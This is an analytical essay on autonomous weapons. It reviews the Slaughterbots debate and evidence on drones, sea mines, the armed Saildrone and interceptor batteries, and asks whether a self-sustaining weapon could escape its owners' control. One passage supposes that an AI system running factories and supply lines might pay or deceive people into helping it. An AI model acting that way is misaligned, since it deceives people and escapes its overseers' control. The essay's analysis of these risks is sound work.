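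PolitiFact debunked a claim, circulated with computer-generated footage, that military robots had killed 29 people in a Japanese laboratory. *Parody video shows ‘military robots ready for war’* (O'Rourke, 2022) traced another supposed military robot to a comedy video from 2019.

Some experts thought *Slaughterbots* was misleading. Peter Lee, who studies politics and ethics, wrote under the heading "Overactive imagination risks panic and distress" in the debate *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?* (Lee and Wright, 2017). Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, called the film "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by CNAS (2017) and objected to its "leaps of logic". In the film, armed forces build tiny drones, terrorists quickly get hold of them, and mass killings follow around the world.

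Four supporters of the film, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, replied that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction", as quoted in bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). Such weapons are scalable because a small group could launch a thousand drones that find their own victims, whereas an attack with a thousand piloted drones needs roughly a thousand pilots. The four also argued that an arms race in autonomous weapons would shift power from states to groups that treaties and trade do little to restrain.

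In his final response, published by CNAS (2018), Scharre said the two sides could agree on what was technically feasible and still disagree about what people would do with it. He saw that as a question about politics and institutions as much as engineering. He also acknowledged the danger of armed groups using drones, citing a recent attack with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and predicting more like it.

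Several parts of the film have since moved closer to reality:

| In the film | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Small quadcopters carry explosives | Deployed in large numbers in Ukraine, though most are much bigger than a palm |
| A drone selects its target by camera | Demonstrated once in Sweden; barely combat-tested, in Russia's attack on a gas station |
| A drone with no link to an operator selects and kills people | Claimed by Kokhanovskyy |
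| A drone recognises a particular face | Claimed in the Turkish company STM's early advertising for the Kargu-2 |
| Drones attack as a swarm | A Ukrainian specialist saw six Russian drones flying together; STM advertised swarms of up to 20 |
| Terrorists release thousands of self-targeting drones | No known case |

Scharre's criticism of the plot has held up fairly well, since nobody is known to have used drones for the kind of massacre the film shows. But "science fiction" would be a very misleading description of the components. Within nine years, Russia was sending plywood drones at Ukrainian cities with an ordinary object detector and a small Nvidia computer inside.

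The film's drones select particular people, which is the part hardest to find in reality. A "person" detector only has to find a human shape, but to kill one activist in a crowd, a drone would need a clear view of the face, a good reference photograph and very few false matches. If its software wrongly matched one stranger in a thousand, a crowd of 5,000 would produce about five false matches. That might matter to an attacker who wanted to kill only the activist, but a group that wanted to kill everyone in the crowd would not need face recognition.

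## Does any machine both choose targets and keep itself running?

No known machine does both. Weapons that choose their own targets run on energy that people supply. Machines that run on sunlight, wind or waves are either unarmed or rely on a person to choose targets.

| | People supply the energy | Machine recharges at a dock or power line | Machine collects ambient energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | Curiosity rover | Warehouse robots, Nomadic's power-line drones | Wave Glider, Zephyr, Opportunity |
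| Armed, and a person selects the target | Drones with terminal guidance | No known case in service | Saildrone Surveyor in a 2026 test, though it also has a diesel engine |
| Armed, and the machine selects the target | Phalanx, Harpy, influence mines, arguably the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | No known case | No known case |

The energy column needs careful reading in cases like Phalanx. The gun can stay switched on for as long as its ship has electricity, so nobody recharges it, but the crew has to keep the ship fuelled.

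### Mines that wait on a battery

Sea mines come closest to both choosing targets and keeping themselves running, because they select what to attack and can wait for months without anyone tending them. The newest American example is Hammerhead, a moored mine that releases a torpedo when it detects the sound of a submarine. Its processor determines whether a contact is hostile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026).

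Hammerhead is in production, but it isn't clear whether any are in the water. The US Navy (2025) listed it as under development in May 2025. The Navy has since ordered another 188 under a $229.7 million contract change, and the work is due by October 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system*. That is about $1.2 million each, including some support equipment.

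The mine cannot gather its own energy. StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2026) reports that each Hammerhead has a battery pack at the bottom of its tube. An Indian influence mine uses a non-rechargeable lithium battery, according to *Multi - Influential Ground Mines*, a product page from its maker, Bharat Dynamics.

A mine can wait a long time on a battery because listening takes little power. If it drew a tenth of a watt from a one-kilowatt-hour battery, it would last 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. The Danish quadcopter would use up the same battery in about an hour and a half of flight.

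This hypothetical mine needs 2.4 watt-hours a day. SOLO-TREC, the research float that ran on temperature differences in the sea, generated about twice that. A designer couldn't copy the float directly, because it collected energy by moving between warm and cold water and a moored mine stays at one depth. Still, a mine that powers its own sensors looks feasible, and energy is probably not the main reason nobody is known to have built one.

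Armed forces have good reasons not to want a machine that does both. A sea mine that never ran out of power could still threaten their own ships after the war. One of the protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires anti-personnel land mines scattered by aircraft or guns to be designed to destroy themselves within 30 days. These mines also need a backup, such as a battery that goes flat, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The protocol doesn't cover anti-ship mines at sea, but the same reasoning applies to them, because an energy supply that renewed itself would remove the safeguard of a battery running out.

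### A sailing drone with two missiles

Saildrone (2026) reports that its 20-metre Surveyor fired two missiles off Hawaii in the summer of 2026 during RIMPAC, a large naval exercise. The boat can stay at sea for months and carries radar, cameras and detection software based on machine learning. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the missiles, says the project took six months from concept to demonstration.

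In its missile test, the Surveyor probably neither found nor selected its target, although on paper it has most of what a self-sustaining autonomous weapon would need. Both companies describe the missiles' fire-control system as "remotely operated". The target was a stand-in for a fast surface craft, and The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Completes Missile Launch Test Aboard its Sail-Powered Surveyor* (2026) reports that the target data came from another craft. Before the test, Army Recognition had written that armed Saildrones would shoot "with human authorization" and that the US Navy still had to write rules to keep them under control.

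The test also provides little evidence of how well the weapon performs. Saildrone calls it a success and reports two launches, but does not mention a hit in its announcements. The grade "demonstrated" fits only the remote launch of a missile from the boat.

Saildrone's next vessel, the 52-metre Spectre, will be able to carry far more weapons, including a large containerised missile launcher. The company recommends the version with its rigid wing for quiet submarine hunting and the wingless version for "high-speed kinetic strikes". The Spectre is supposed to reach 30 knots, and as a rough rule, doubling a ship's speed takes eight times the power. Wind and sunlight can keep a slow surveillance boat at sea for months, but a boat that has to travel at high speed needs an engine and someone to refuel it.

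Solar aircraft are even worse candidates. Zephyr weighs about 75 kilograms, and one missile of the kind the Surveyor fired weighs about 50. Zephyr could help find a target, but a person or another machine would have to carry out the attack.

### Batteries of interceptor drones

An automatic launch station could come close to doing both in another way, by keeping armed drones charged and sending them out whenever a target appears. The planned Ukrainian battery ALITA would have 64 interceptor drones and only two operators. There is no public sign that it has entered service. Internetua's *Дрони-перехоплювачі в Україні* (2026), a survey from late November, lists six well-known Ukrainian interceptor designs but not ALITA. This is only weak evidence that ALITA isn't in service, since the survey covers individual drones and ALITA is a whole battery.

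Two operators could in principle approve every attack. If all 64 drones took off within ten minutes, each operator would have about 19 seconds per drone. That might be enough to confirm that a radar track is a Shahed, if the operator had nothing else to do.

Ukrainian interceptors already automate most of an interception, but an operator still chooses which Shahed to attack. *Next-generation interceptors*, an announcement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says that one system automates 95 percent of the cycle from launch to destruction, so the remaining 5 percent includes choosing the target. LITAVR, a rival system, also flies the whole interception by itself, and 24 Kanal's report (2026) says that its operator only launches it and confirms the strike.

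The developers of another interceptor, SEEDIS, said at an arms fair in Riyadh in February 2026 that it could detect targets, work out a path and strike without direct human input, according to UNITED24 Media. They were still completing their tests, so its target selection is only a claim.

Even a battery that did all this would run out of drones long before it ran out of electricity. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts the success rate of interceptor missions at more than 60 percent. At 60 percent, 64 drones would bring down about 38 attackers, but Russia can send hundreds in a day. Bringing unused drones back isn't easy either. Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) says that a multicopter interceptor may not have enough charge for a second attempt after a miss, and that landing one with explosives on board is dangerous.

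### What people still supply

Ammunition is the clearest limit. A Hammerhead has one torpedo, and the Surveyor's launcher holds two missiles. An attack drone is itself the ammunition. None of these machines can reload, so finding their own energy would only let them wait longer before firing their last shot.

People also do many small physical jobs that are easy to overlook when a machine is called "autonomous". Euromaidan Press watched a Ukrainian soldier fasten an interceptor's wires with zip ties, tighten its four propellers onto their motors, strap on the battery and mount the explosive charge. The soldier and a trainer then carried it to the launch point and waited for the order to arm it. A newer interceptor can take off, fly to the target area and identify possible targets automatically, but RBC-Ukraine reports that it needs a crew of at least three, one of whom drives and handles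 the explosives.

A machine that survives its mission needs maintenance, and published studies show that ground robots have failed often. In 2005 the roboticists Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy reviewed ten studies of ground robots in military and rescue work and found that the robots averaged only 6 to 20 hours between failures. At that rate, a robot working around the clock would fail 36 to 120 times in a 30-day month. Some of those failures were minor, and designs have presumably improved since then. But an armed robot that had to work alone for a month would need to be far more reliable or be able to repair itself.

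Machines do much better in calmer surroundings. A Wave Glider crossed the Pacific in a little over a year. Opportunity lasted more than 14 years on Mars and is the best evidence that a machine can go a very long time without repair. But it was extremely expensive, and its motors had little work to do because it drove only about 45 kilometres in total, or less than nine metres a day. It also faced no attacks, and engineers on Earth kept sending it commands and new software.

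A weapon needs software updates more than a rover does, because its enemies adapt by building new decoys, changing their radar signals and painting their vehicles. Without updates, a target profile gradually becomes less useful to the owner and perhaps more dangerous to everyone else, because civilian traffic changes too. Hammerhead has a communications module that can receive updates, so its designers evidently expect people to stay involved after laying it.

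Manufacture is another obstacle. The Molniya is made of plywood, but its computer came from Nvidia, whose chips depend on some of the most complicated factories in the world. Being able to cut plywood in a forest would not help a robot make those chips.

### Robots that take parts from other robots

Some researchers want robots to do part of this work themselves. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at Columbia University with robots that grow by adding modules and can discard a module that has stopped working. The paper drew wide attention when a journal published it in 2025.

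The modules, called Truss Links, are motorised bars that weigh 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Each end holds a swivelling magnet, so bars can join at almost any angle. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, three bars formed a triangle and three others formed a star. The two shapes joined, crawled off a ledge and folded against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a downhill slope.

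Another experiment is closer to repair. A tetrahedral robot with a walking stick crawled up to a spare bar and latched onto it. The old stick contracted, released its magnets and rolled away down the slope. The robot toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the spare and walked off with it, all in a little over six minutes.

The old, "dead" bar still had working motors. Truss Links are programmed to let go when their battery gets low, and they need their motors to do it, so a bar with a jammed motor might have stayed attached. The experiment therefore shows a robot replacing a part that is running out of power, which is easier than replacing one that has broken.

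People also did much more than the word "metabolism" suggests. An operator at a keyboard controlled the bars in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a short programmed movement. The researchers supplied finished bars with charged batteries and built a course with the right slopes, ledge and obstacle. They adjusted this course over 37 attempts to fold the tetrahedron, and after the last adjustment the operator needed six tries to succeed. In a separate test, one robot lifted others into shape through a slot in a platform. Once the researchers had settled on a set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. The causes of failure included operator errors, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi.

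Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat shape that precedes the tetrahedron appeared in 44 percent of the runs, but the tetrahedron apparently never did. They conclude that it would have appeared with more runs, so the bars could "grow" even by moving at random. That may be true, but if none of the 2,000 runs succeeded, the chance of success is probably less than about 0.15 percent per run.

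Wyder and colleagues' definition of robot metabolism allows people to provide energy and ready-made robot parts. Each bar contains more than $200 worth of materials, and the robots can't make any of them. Robot metabolism could eventually be useful on a battlefield full of wrecked drones, if the drones used standard modules and the robot could tell good parts from bad. Wyder and colleagues call applications "distant but inevitable", but their results are much stronger evidence that applications are distant than that they are inevitable.

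### Could a self-sustaining weapon escape control?

No machine is known to both choose targets and keep itself running. The fear is that such a weapon might go on choosing targets after its owners wanted it to stop, and that they could neither recall it nor wait for it to run out of power. For that to happen on a large scale, several things would have to be true of the same machine.

| Premise | Evidence |
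|---|---|
| It selects targets without a person | Harpy and influence mines do this in service |
| Nobody can call it back | Recovered Molniyas had no antenna for a control link |
| It collects its own energy | Ocean craft do, but no known weapon that selects its own targets |
| It replaces its ammunition and worn parts | No known weapon does; Truss Links swapped one module under human control |
| People can't find and destroy it | Mines are hard to clear; there is no known case of a self-sustaining weapon evading its owners |

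The first two premises are well supported, and the third is true of unarmed machines. The fourth is the weakest. Without new ammunition, the damage a runaway weapon can do is limited by what it carried when its owners lost control. A Surveyor that somehow began to choose its own targets could make two missile attacks, after which it would be a drifting hazard.

A more limited version of the argument is already true. Mines from both world wars have killed people long after the fighting ended, and many of them had no battery because they detonated on contact with a ship or a foot. They escaped control in the sense that nobody could switch them off, but this was because they were simple and numerous, not because they harvested energy.

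Someone who takes the larger fear seriously could reply that a weapon doesn't need to repair itself if other machines can do it. Automated factories could build the parts, and robots could deliver them. An AI system running this network might also pay or deceive people into helping. This would solve the problem of ammunition, but it would also make foraging unnecessary, because a network that can deliver missiles can deliver fuel. The danger would then lie in who or what controls the factories and supply lines, and it would matter very little whether a weapon had a solar panel.

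### Many weapons with short lives

A more modest worry is that people could launch very large numbers of cheap weapons that each fly for less than an hour and choose a target with nobody watching. If an army launched 10,000 such drones a month and 2 percent of them attacked the wrong thing, there would be 200 wrong attacks a month, even though none of the drones ever recharged or came back.

Mass production is the best-supported premise. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in a year, or about 270 a day, according to its National Security and Defense Council, and interceptors are only one kind of drone. The trial in Sweden also provides evidence that a cheap drone can select targets, and the gas station attack in Zaporizhzhia provides weaker evidence.

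No one has yet shown a machine that both chooses its own targets and keeps itself running. Most of the drones that Ukraine and Russia launch in large numbers still attack targets a person picked. The 2 percent figure is invented too. The danger would also depend heavily on what the drones were hunting. An interceptor that looks for Shaheds over empty fields has few ways to hurt anyone, although it could hit friendly aircraft, as Patriot missiles did in 2003.

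Much less would have to change for weapons to choose their own targets than for them to keep themselves running. An army that already has the drones and the detectors could let the drones choose targets by changing a setting and a rule, and jamming gives it a reason to do so. A self-sustaining weapon would still need a way to rearm and repair itself, which nobody has demonstrated even in a laboratory.

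Unlike a minefield, short-lived drones stop attacking within an hour of the last launch because their batteries run out, so a commander can end the attacks by launching no more. But to do that in time, the commander has to learn that the drones are hitting the wrong targets, and a drone without a link can't send back a picture of the target it chose.
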